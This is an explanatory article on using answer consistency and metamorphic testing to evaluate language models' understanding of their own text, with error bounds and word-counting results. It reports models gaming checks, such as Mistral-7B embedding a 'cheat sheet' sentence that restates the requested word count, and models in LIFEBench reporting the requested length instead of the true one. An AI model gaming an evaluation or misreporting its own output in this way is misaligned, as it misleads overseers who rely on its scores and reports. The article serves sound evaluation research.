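# Answer consistency as a measure of a language model's self-knowledge

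## Testing a model on text it wrote itself

Answer consistency is a way to test a large language model without knowing the right answers. The tester takes a text that the model wrote, changes it in a way that cannot alter the correct answer to some question, and asks the model that question about both versions. If the model's two answers differ, at least one of them is wrong.

Most tests of language models rely on an answer key, a set of correct answers established independently of the model. Keys cost money to produce, and in specialised subjects they require experts' time. In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave this expense as one reason for having the model write its own test material. They called the ability they were testing "self-knowledge".

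### Three meanings of self-knowledge

Other researchers had already used the term "self-knowledge", or similar ideas, for different abilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can tell which questions they can answer, using two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer it has proposed being correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly, before it has proposed an answer. The researchers scored P(IK) against the fraction of correct answers the model gave when asked the same question many times. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a narrower skill, recognising questions nobody can answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. It used 1,032 of these questions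 and 2,337 answerable ones, and checked whether a model's reply expressed uncertainty. GPT-4 scored 75.47% and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%, though this comparison is now dated. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of unanswerable questions that were recognised with the share of uncertain replies that were justified. Both studies need outside information about which answers are right or which questions have no answer.

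A second meaning of self-knowledge is access to one's own internal states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) called this introspection and defined it as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from one's training data. For example, they asked a model whether its output for a given prompt would be an odd or an even number, then ran the prompt to check. A correct prediction alone would be weak evidence of introspection, because another model might predict the output equally well. So they trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and compared their predictions. Llama 3 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour. The result held for simple tasks, but the models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories.

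Tan and colleagues used "self-knowledge" in a third sense, to mean a model's understanding of text it has produced. They reversed the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", to ask whether a model understands what it *can* create. From here on, self-knowledge has this meaning unless stated otherwise. The three abilities need not go together. For example, a model could accurately report that it is bad at counting and predict that its next count will be an odd number, but still miscount the words in a paragraph it just wrote.

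### The generate-then-verify test

The basic procedure of Tan and colleagues has two steps. First, they use a question-generating prompt to have the model write a text with a stated property, which they will ask about later. Their example is "Generate a paragraph with exactly 56 words in total." The model writes a paragraph, x. The prompt already contains the expected answer, a = 56.

In the second step, which takes place in a separate run, the model receives the paragraph together with a question-verifying prompt: "How many words are there in the following paragraph?" It returns an answer, written â. In the illustration â is 63. Since 56 and 63 differ, the model scores 0 on this paragraph; had it answered 56, it would have scored 1. For n paragraphs the score is the average:

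score = (1/n) × Σ 1[aᵢ = âᵢ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and Σ adds the results for paragraphs 1 to n. The separate run keeps the original instruction out of the conversation, so the model can't copy the number 56 from it without using the paragraph.

The same method works for many other properties. Tan and colleagues asked the model for Python code that produces a given result, then asked what the code produces. They asked for a celebrity born on a given date, then asked whether that person was born on that date. In one task the model also supplied the expected answer. It gave the title of a scientific paper and its catalogue number, and in the separate run it had to give the number for that title.

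The expected answer in this test comes from the instruction, so it may be wrong for the text the model wrote. In the word-counting case, the expected answer is 56 because the instruction requested 56 words, but the paragraph may have 60. A model that correctly counts 60 then scores 0, while one that answers 56 scores 1. The score therefore measures whether the answer matches the instruction, and the text may match neither.

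### A new question for an old paragraph

Writing fresh text for every property is wasteful, so Tan and colleagues asked whether a tester could reuse a paragraph for a question it was not written for. Suppose the tester now wants to know whether the model can count the prepositions (words such as "of", "in" and "under") in the 56-word paragraph. The prompt that produced the paragraph specified a number of words but did not mention prepositions, so there is no a to compare with â. The tester could count the prepositions by hand, but that would mean making an answer key, which the method was meant to avoid.

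Their solution is to compare the model's answer with another answer from the same model. The tester looks for a change to the paragraph that leaves the true answer to the new question as it was. For prepositions, cutting the first sentence and pasting it at the end will do: every word is still there, so the number of prepositions is the same, whatever it is. The model then answers the question about the original and, in a separate run, about the rearranged version. The score for one paragraph is

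s(x) = 1[ LLM(q, x) = LLM(q, τ(x)) ]

Here x is the paragraph and q is the question-verifying prompt for the new task. LLM(q, x) is the answer the model gives when it receives both. τ (tau) is the change, and τ(x) is the paragraph after the change. As before, 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. A change that meets the condition on τ is called a property-preserving rewrite, and the average of s(x) over all the paragraphs is called the consistency score.

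Suppose a model gives two counts of the prepositions in each of four paragraphs: 14 and 14, 11 and 12, 9 and 9, and 10 and 10. Three of the four pairs agree, so the consistency score is 0.75. The score doesn't use the true counts, so two answers of 14 agree even if the paragraph has 17 prepositions.

Whether the rewrite τ preserves the answer depends on the question. Moving a sentence doesn't change the number of prepositions or words, but it can change the answer to "What is the fifth word?", so a tester has to check the rewrite again for each new question.

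For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Tan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero. At that setting, asking the same question twice about the unchanged paragraph would nearly always produce the same answer, so the comparison would reveal very little. The rewrite gives the model a different input, so its answers can differ even at temperature zero.

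Tan and colleagues also tried a version in which the model writes the second text. For word counts, the tester asks the model to write a new paragraph with the same number of words as the old one, then compares the model's counts for the two. This version also needs no expected answer, but it adds another source of error. If the counts differ, the model may have miscounted, or it may have counted correctly but written a paragraph of the wrong length. The second explanation is impossible when the tester moves a sentence by a fixed rule.

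### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Software testers had to check outputs without knowing the correct answers long before language models existed. They call a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct a "test oracle", and the lack of a practical one the "oracle problem". Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* with a program that computes sines. If it returns −0.5365 for sin(12), most people could not tell whether that is correct without a second program, which they would also have to trust. But trigonometry guarantees that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the outputs.

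*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) gives numbers for the same example, in degrees. A sine program returns 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 180° − 57.3°. The outputs should be identical, so the tester can tell that the program has a fault without knowing the sine of 57.3°.

The method is called metamorphic testing and goes back to a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. When a program passes a test, testers usually set that test aside, although the program may still contain faults that the test did not reveal. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed using the passed test to build the next one. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving simultaneous linear equations. It solved a system of three equations correctly, but after two of the equations changed places, which cannot affect the solution, it reported that there was no solution.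 The obvious check, substituting the first solution back into the equations, would not have exposed the fault. This example is similar to the moved sentence, because in both cases the answer must stay the same when the same parts are put in a different order.

Segura and colleagues point out that testers had used identities to check numerical programs before 1998. Metamorphic testing extended the idea from identities to relations of any type. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 2018 review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function over two or more inputs and their corresponding outputs. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what the function is supposed to compute. The tester starts with a source input and constructs a follow-up input from it. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a necessary property but not a metamorphic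 relation, because it concerns one input at a time. A metamorphic relation doesn't have to be an equality. For example, a search engine should return at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword plus another.

Tan and colleagues do not cite this literature, but their formula fits the definition. The paragraph x is the source input, τ(x) is the follow-up input, and the relation requires the two answers to be equal. The function under test is the model together with the fixed question q. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) explicitly require that only the text change between the two runs, because a change in the instructions would make the outputs hard to compare.

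A program whose outputs violate a relation that should hold has a fault, but satisfying the relation does not prove the program correct. Whether a test finds the fault depends heavily on which relation the tester picks. The 2004 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a faulty sine program that gave correct values for five familiar angles, from 0 to π/2. They used those angles as source inputs for ten relations. The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) exposed the fault at two of the five angles. The equally valid relation sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) exposed it at none, so a tester who tried only that relation on these angles would have missed the fault.

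Language models make the oracle problem worse because many of their tasks have several acceptable outputs. Metamorphic testing has become a common response. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. In a typical test, replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change whether a model labels the review positive.

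### When the program also wrote the input

In metamorphic testing, the source inputs, such as the angle given to a sine program, normally come from outside the program. According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, earlier studies generated 57% of them at random and took another 34% from existing collections of tests. Tan and colleagues take them from the model under test, which changes what a failure might mean. A model may contradict itself about a stranger's legal contract simply because the contract is difficult, but difficulty is a less plausible explanation when the text is a plain paragraph the model wrote itself. Tan and colleagues therefore expected a model with self-knowledge to score close to 100%.

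They expect this because a person who makes up a question and its answer can easily answer it when someone else asks. That is reasonable for the 56-word paragraph, where the number was part of the task from the beginning. It is less convincing for a reused paragraph, because people can write a good paragraph without knowing how many prepositions it contains, and would have to count them like any other reader. Inconsistent answers about a reused paragraph do show a failure to analyse a text, but it is arguable whether having written the text should have made the task any easier.

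It is also unclear what makes this knowledge *self*-knowledge. In the separate run, the model receives its own paragraph just as it would receive anyone else's. Kadavath and colleagues noted the same difficulty in their experiments, where the models had no way to distinguish their own words from a third party's. The consistency formula has no term for the author of x, so a tester could calculate the score in the same way for a newspaper article. Testing whether authorship matters would require comparing a model's consistency on its own text with its consistency on similar text by others, much as Binder and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by a second model. Tan and colleagues tested each model on its own text and did not include that comparison.

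Testing a model on text it wrote itself gives the tester as many inputs as the model will produce. It also makes models harder to rank, because a model that writes short, simple sentences gets an easier test than one that writes long, complicated ones. Two models with the same consistency score may therefore have been tested on texts of quite different difficulty.

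## What agreement between two answers proves, and what the rewrite must satisfy

If a model counts 11 prepositions in a paragraph, and 12 after the tester has moved a sentence within it, at least one count is wrong. The tester can't tell which, and both may be wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the same inference to find mistakes in tasks where people can't establish the right answer, such as forecasting.

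### The error bound

The same reasoning limits how accurate a model can be over a whole set of paragraphs. Let there be n pairs, each with an original and a rewritten version, and let C be the consistency score. The answers differ in n(1 − C) pairs, and each of these pairs contains at least one wrong answer. The model gave 2n answers in total, so

average error ≥ n(1 − C) / 2n = (1 − C) / 2

A consistency score of 0.30 therefore means an average error of at least 0.35, which caps average accuracy at 0.65.

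The average covers both versions of each paragraph. A model with a score of 0.30 could be right about every original and wrong about 70% of the rewritten versions. The cap of 0.65 applies to the originals alone only if the model is equally accurate on both versions.

Asking about more versions can tighten the limit. If five versions of a paragraph get the answers 14, 14, 13, 15 and 14, at most three of the five are right, because only one number can be correct. If a question has only two possible answers, and the model answers "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, exactly one answer is wrong.

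### Agreement and the constant answerer

Agreement between two sets of answers doesn't limit how many of them can be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, explains that two experts who disagree on any question in a test can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, their shared score could be anything from zero to perfect.

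A model that answers "12" whenever someone asks it to count the prepositions in a paragraph has a consistency score of 1, because its two answers always agree. Its accuracy is the share of paragraphs that contain exactly 12 prepositions, which may be zero. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models to be consistent, but they acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with overly cautious answers that never contradict one another and are of little use.

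Human judgements can also be consistent but inaccurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task of predicting bloggers' gender from their posts. Its only consistency rule is that two posts cannot each be ranked above the other. The human labels always followed this rule, but only 60% of them were correct on the test set.

Even when answers disagree, logic alone may give only a loose limit. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) uses unlabelled data to build an alarm for two-option judgements, which Corrada-Emmanuel's method extends. In one example, two judges, GPT-4 and a vote among the researchers who had built the benchmark, marked each of 25 pairs of chatbot outputs as a win for the first, a win for the second or a tie. Using only the number of times each judge chose each label, Corrada-Emmanuel showed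 that at least one judge had to be below about 46% accuracy on at least one label. Measured against human experts' votes, the worst accuracy was about 14%. The bound (1 − C)/2 is loose in the same way, since it counts one error in each disagreeing pair and none in the others.

### How shared errors change the meaning of agreement

How much an agreed answer is worth depends on whether the model makes the same mistake twice. Take a question with five options and a model that is right 70% of the time on both versions of a text. Suppose first that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one version makes a mistake on the other no more likely. Suppose also that they are evenly spread, so that the model picks each of the four wrong options with probability 0.30/4 = 0.075. Then:

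- both answers are right with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49;
- both answers are the same wrong option with probability 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225;
- C is the sum of these, about 0.51;
- an agreed answer is right with probability 0.49/0.5125, or about 96%.

Now suppose the model repeats every mistake exactly. C rises to 1, but an agreed answer is right only 70% of the time. The table adds two other cases with the same accuracy.

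| How the errors fall | C | Agreed answers that are right | Lower bound on error, (1 − C)/2 | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread over four wrong options | 0.51 | 96% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Independent, all on one wrong option | 0.58 | 84% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Half of second answers copy the first, the rest are independent and evenly spread | 0.76 | 79% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Fully shared | 1.00 | 70% | 0 | 0.30 |

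From the top row to the bottom, the consistency score nearly doubles while accuracy stays the same, and an agreed answer becomes less likely to be correct. A model that scores higher than another may therefore be more accurate, or it may only repeat its mistakes more often. The second row also describes a yes-or-no question, where independent errors coincide more often because there is only one wrong answer.

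### Preserving the answer and preserving the meaning

All of this assumes that the question has one right answer. Some grammarians class "before" in "before she left" as a preposition, and others class it as a conjunction. A model that counts it as a preposition in one run but not in the other has given two defensible answers, unless the question specifies the definition. Cho and colleagues had the same problem when they asked models how Charles II was related to Charles I. "Son" and "successor" are both correct, but their automatic comparison treated such pairs as contradictions.

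A rewrite of a question with one right answer must leave that answer unchanged. Research on consistency usually requires instead that the rewrite preserve the meaning of the text. For example, *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines a self-consistent model as one that gives equivalent responses to prompts with equivalent meanings. The paper notes that what counts as equivalent varies from task to task.

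Reordering sentences can change a text's meaning without changing its words. If the first sentence of "The bridge fell into the river. Engineers then inspected it for cracks." is moved to the end, the inspection seems to come before the collapse, but the text still has two prepositions, "into" and "for". A paraphrase can change the words and keep the meaning. "She left because of the rain" and "The rain made her leave" describe the same event, but the first has six words and the second has five, and only the first contains "of". The table applies three rewrites to four questions.

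| Rewrite | How many words? | How many prepositions? | What is the fifth word? | What does the text claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the first sentence to the end | Same answer | Same answer | Usually changes | May change |
| Paraphrase | May change | May change | May change | Same answer |
| Replace "Paris" with "Rome" | Same answer | Same answer | Same, unless "Paris" is fifth | Changes |

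A small change of wording can also preserve the correct answer to one question but change it for another. Cho and colleagues point out that "the tallest building" and "the highest building" lead to the same factual answer. But changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may properly raise a score for how positive the review is.

Some rewrites will change the answer without the tester noticing, and the error bound has to allow for them. Let r be the share of all pairs with a faulty rewrite of this kind. In such a pair, two different answers can both be right. In the worst case every faulty rewrite is in a disagreeing pair, which leaves a share of 1 − C − r that must contain an error. The bound becomes

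average error ≥ (1 − C − r) / 2

With C = 0.30 and r = 0.10, the lower bound on error falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Once r reaches 1 − C, the bound is zero and the disagreements no longer show that the model made any errors. The allowance for faulty rewrites matters in natural language. Cho and colleagues confirmed only 62% of the apparent failures they checked by hand, and faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. Faulty rewrites can also hide errors. If a rewrite changes the true answer and the model gives the same answer both times, at least one answer is wrong, but the pair counts as a success.

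### Further conditions on the rewrite

The tester must be able to know that a rewrite leaves the answer unchanged without knowing the answer. If the question is how many prepositions a passage contains, moving a sentence meets this condition because it adds and removes no words. Replacing a sentence with another that has equally many prepositions doesn't, because the tester would have to count the prepositions in both. In chess, rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. An amateur can verify this from the rules, even if no human can evaluate the position as well as the program under test. Fluri and colleagues applied such changes to 200,000 positions and compared the evaluations before and after from Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. On its scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the two evaluations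 differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

Paraphrases written by a language model are harder to trust, because someone has to either check each one or rely on the model that wrote it. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the three models they were testing, for their more complex rewrites, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

A useful rewrite also changes something that a shortcut would depend on. Suppose a model estimates the number of prepositions from the length of the paragraph, counting one for every eight words. Moving a sentence leaves the length unchanged, so the model gives the same estimate twice and passes. The tester could expose this shortcut by adding "The old dog slept." to the end of every paragraph. The added sentence has no prepositions, so the true answer stays the same, but the estimate may go up. The tester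 only has to check these four words for prepositions, however many paragraphs there are.

Neither the text nor the conversation may state the answer. When Tan and colleagues told models to act as experts in counting, Mistral-7B began to write sentences such as "This paragraph, my friends, consists of precisely 58 words." A model in a later run can repeat the 58 without counting, even if the rewrite moves that sentence elsewhere in the paragraph. The conversation can also reveal the answer. GPT-4 scored 0.03 on the word-counting task in separate runs, but 1.00 when the instruction that had produced the paragraph was still in the conversation. In a consistency test, the model can also copy its first answer if the tester asks about both versions in one conversation.

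The rewrite should be no harder to process than the original. If it is harder, a disagreement still proves an error, but the error may come only from the added difficulty. In an extreme case from Cho and colleagues, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Answer keys for their original texts indicate how often a rewrite may cause the error. In about 11% of all test pairs, the model answered the original correctly but failed the consistency check, which suggests a problem with the second answer. In about 10%, it failed the check and also answered the original incorrectly. Rotating a chessboard avoids most of this problem because no orientation is inherently more complicated than another. A paragraph with its opening sentence moved to the end may read less smoothly, although this should matter less for counting prepositions than for following an argument.

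Finally, the tester should ask about the unchanged text twice, to measure how often the model disagrees with itself by chance. If a model agrees with itself on 80% of unchanged paragraphs and 75% of rewritten ones, the rewrite doesn't explain most of its inconsistency. Disagreement about unchanged text still proves error, so the bound holds, but it doesn't show that the model is sensitive to where a sentence stands. Tan and colleagues ran their five open models at default settings, which can let answers vary by chance, so some of those models' inconsistency may be random. Setting the temperature to zero may not remove all of this variation, because some models still choose at random between equally likely words. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed pairs nine more times to measure how stable the failures were. Of these pairs, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% in at least six.

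### Consistency under negation

Other research tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, and its main difficulty is relevant to this test. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, instead of its written answers. The method was meant to recover correct answers even from a model whose written output is false.

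The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the remaining difference doesn't merely reflect the last word. A small formula called a probe converts the activations into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" statement is true, and p⁻, that the "No" statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

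loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5 for both, just as a model can be consistent by always answering "12". The second term prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to 0.

The training uses no correct answers. Burns and colleagues argued that it should still find truth, because few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in this way. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for a strong method based on the models' outputs. The loss doesn't identify which of a probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so the researchers scored each probe under whichever labelling made it more accurate.

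*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that features other than knowledge can also be consistent under negation. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Suppose a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even if h is unrelated to the correct answers. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss that classifies the questions in any chosen way.

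The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, or that a simple probe can compute every such feature from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with the language model Chinchilla, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict what Alice thought of the film. In a model trained to follow instructions, a similar effect appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion.

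*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. It tested them on political statements that could be classified by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods classified the statements by leaning, even when the prompt specified accuracy. Combining several predictors only partly helped.

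### How far the proof carries over

The first theorem has a direct counterpart when the rewrite moves a sentence within a paragraph. Let g be any feature of the paragraph that stays the same after the move, such as the number of commas or letters. A model that reports g when the tester asks for the number of prepositions has a consistency score of 1. So does a model that always counts two prepositions too many.

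The two cases differ in how many features the consistency rule excludes as the basis for a model's answers. Consistency under negation excludes no yes-or-no feature of the question. Moving a sentence excludes some features of the paragraph, such as the length of its first sentence, and adding "The old dog slept." also excludes the total number of words. Suppose a tester could use every rewrite that preserves the number of prepositions, including replacing the whole paragraph with another that has equally many. A model that passed every time would give the same answer for any two paragraphs with the same number of prepositions. Its answers would depend only on the true number, but they might not equal it. A model that always says "12" would pass, as would one that counts two too many. Edits that change the number of prepositions would expose the first model, but not necessarily the second.

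Contrast-consistent search also differs in that it trains a probe to be consistent, so the probe can settle on whichever consistent feature is easiest to find. Tan and colleagues train nothing in their consistency test. The model answers an explicit question in words and isn't rewarded for agreeing with itself. The proof still shows that something other than knowledge could produce consistency, but it doesn't make it likely that a consistent model is relying on an irrelevant feature, such as the number of commas. Experiments are needed to determine whether shortcuts or shared mistakes actually produce the agreement.

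### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can be good evidence even when it proves nothing. If someone counts the coins in a jar twice and gets 137 both times, 137 is probably right, because two careless counts would rarely be off by the same amount. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might similarly help detect dishonest answers, on the assumption that it is easier for a model to be consistent when it is telling the truth.

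The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a wrong answer is to recur. In the example with five options and independent errors, a second answer matches a correct first answer with probability 0.70 and a wrong one with probability 0.075. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by 0.70/0.075, or about 9. The factor is only 2.3 with two options, but about 114 with 50. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, such as "How many prepositions are there?", than on yes-or-no questions. This advantage shrinks if wrong counts cluster, for instance on round numbers or just below the true count.

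This defence is weakest where it assumes that the two answers are independent. The same model gives both answers, about nearly identical texts, so whatever caused a mistake in the first is likely to affect the second. The counts from Cho and colleagues allow a rough check. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer about the original text was right about 72% of the time when the original and its rewrite passed the consistency check, and about equally often across all such pairs, including those that failed. Passing the check was therefore almost no evidence that the original answer was correct. These figures combine many kinds of rewrite, some of them faulty and some meant to change the answer, and they come from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Agreement might be stronger evidence with cleaner rewrites.

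A tester could also make shared mistakes less likely by changing how the model reaches its answer, for instance by asking for the number of prepositions in one run and a list of them in another. But even quite different methods can share errors. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a standard statistical technique that doesn't use consistency, and the two agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

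## Counting words: agreement without accuracy

Any text editor can count the words in a paragraph, so a tester can easily check a word count given by a model. That makes word counting a good task for finding out how well scores on the generate-then-verify test reflect accuracy. It is also the only task for which Tan and colleagues reported true counts alongside the scores.

### The 2024 scores and the true counts

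Tan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 paragraphs, with requested lengths from 50 to 149 words, and then counted the words in each paragraph in a separate run. GPT-4's count matched the requested length for three paragraphs and Qwen1.5-7B's for one. The other five models' counts never matched. This surprised the researchers, who had expected counting to be easy for a model that produces text one piece at a time.

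The researchers counted the words themselves to separate errors in writing from errors in counting. Generation accuracy is the share of paragraphs that have the requested number of words. Verification accuracy is the share for which the model's answer matches the true word count. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the sentence "Assume you are an expert in counting numbers" at the start of both prompts.

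| Model | Score | Generation accuracy | Verification accuracy | Score, expert prompt | Generation accuracy, expert prompt | Verification accuracy, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
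| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Tan and colleagues also checked how often a paragraph had the requested length and the model counted its words correctly. This never happened for any model with either prompt, so every point in the score columns came from a wrong count that matched the requested length.

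The seven models gave 1,400 answers over the two prompts. Of these, 108 matched the requested number and earned a point, but all 108 were wrong. Three answers were correct but earned no points because the paragraphs were not the requested length.

This did little harm with the plain prompt, because the scores were near zero and the models really could not count the words, but the score becomes misleading when it rises.

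### How the expert prompt raised the score

Mistral-7B's score went from 0.00 to 0.63 with the expert prompt. Its generation accuracy fell from 0.01 to 0.00 and its verification accuracy stayed at 0.00. Tan and colleagues attributed the rise to sentences like the one about "precisely 58 words", which they called a "cheat sheet". It works as follows, with 71 as an invented true length:

1. The instruction requests 58 words.
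2. Mistral writes a paragraph that includes a sentence giving its length as 58 words. The number comes from the instruction, and the paragraph actually has 71.
3. In the separate run, the model receives the paragraph without the instruction, but the sentence with the 58 is still there.
4. The model answers 58.
5. The answer equals the requested number, so the paragraph scores 1. A correct count of 71 would have scored 0.

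The true counts fit this explanation, since 63 answers matched the requested word count and none matched the text's actual count. Deleting the announcement and asking again would have tested the explanation more directly, but the researchers did not report doing this.

The other increases are harder to explain. GPT-4's score rose from 0.03 to 0.19 while its generation accuracy dropped from 0.08 to 0.01, and Qwen1.5-7B's score rose from 0.01 to 0.12. These models' paragraphs may also have contained announcements, but Tan and colleagues mention them only for Mistral and leave the cause to future work. They describe the expert prompt as having "some positive influence" on self-knowledge. Their true counts don't support that reading, because the extra points were all for wrong answers.

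### Keeping the instruction in the conversation

Leaving the instruction in the conversation gave GPT-4 a score of 1.00 but did not help every model. In another version, the researchers also inserted about 7,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of unrelated text between the paragraph and the question. The table compares these scores with those from separate runs. Its last column is for dual generation, in which the model writes a second paragraph.

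| Model | Separate runs | Instruction visible | Instruction visible, unrelated text inserted | Dual generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

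GPT-4's perfect score measures retrieval, since the model only had to repeat the requested number. If its paragraphs were as inaccurate as in the main experiment, about 92 of its 100 matching answers gave the wrong word count. The version with inserted text is a harder test of retrieval, because the model has to recover the number from further back in the conversation.

Tan and colleagues compared the falls in GPT-4's and Gemma's scores to human forgetting. But GPT-3.5 and Qwen improved. The researchers conjectured that the noise had amplified a weak association, as happens in a physical effect called stochastic resonance, but did not test the idea. GPT-3.5's gain is only six paragraphs in 100 and could be chance. Qwen's gain of 19 is less likely to be. Tan and colleagues also did not explain why both Llama models scored zero with the answer in front of them. These models may have been penalised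 for trying to count, as instructed, instead of copying the answer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later found similar copying in *LIFEBench*, where models wrote to a requested length and then immediately appended their own word count. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its text was a different length. In the paper's examples, models given a short limit wrote too much and underestimated their word count, while models given a long limit wrote too little and overestimated it. Both errors in estimation move the reported count towards the requested one.

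### Writing a second paragraph of the same length

In dual generation, the score is the share of pairs for which the model's counts of its two paragraphs agree. Llama3-8B scored 0.66 on this version, far ahead of GPT-4, after scoring 0.00 on the basic test. The formula reuses the model's count of the first paragraph from the basic test, where all of Llama3-8B's counts were wrong. In all 66 agreeing pairs, the agreed count was therefore wrong for the first paragraph. Even if every second paragraph had exactly the right length, the error bound for C = 0.66 would guarantee an average error of only 0.17, whereas the actual error on the first paragraphs was 1.00.

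Tan and colleagues called the dual-generation results unsatisfactory and did not discuss the jump. A model could produce it without counting in at least two ways. It might give the same few numbers whatever the text. A model that always answers "100" would score about 0.01 on the basic test but 1.00 on this one. The model might also copy most or all of its first paragraph, which would make it easy to match the number of words and would tend to produce the same wrong count. A tester could distinguish these by checking how much the answers vary and how much the two paragraphs overlap.

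### Why the counts were wrong

The 2024 experiments also do not explain why the models counted so badly. One reason may be that models process tokens, which do not line up with words. Tan and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but did not think it should matter much. They analyzed a mechanism only for a different task, counting how often one keyword appears. That analysis used attention, the weights a model places on earlier tokens as it processes new ones, to calculate a second score for each of five models. The two scores were closer in the models that did better. Five models is a small sample, and the analysis does not cover total length.

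They also reported only exact matches. A count of 99 for a 100-word paragraph is scored as wrong, the same as a count of 30, so their figures cannot show whether the models were slightly off or guessing.

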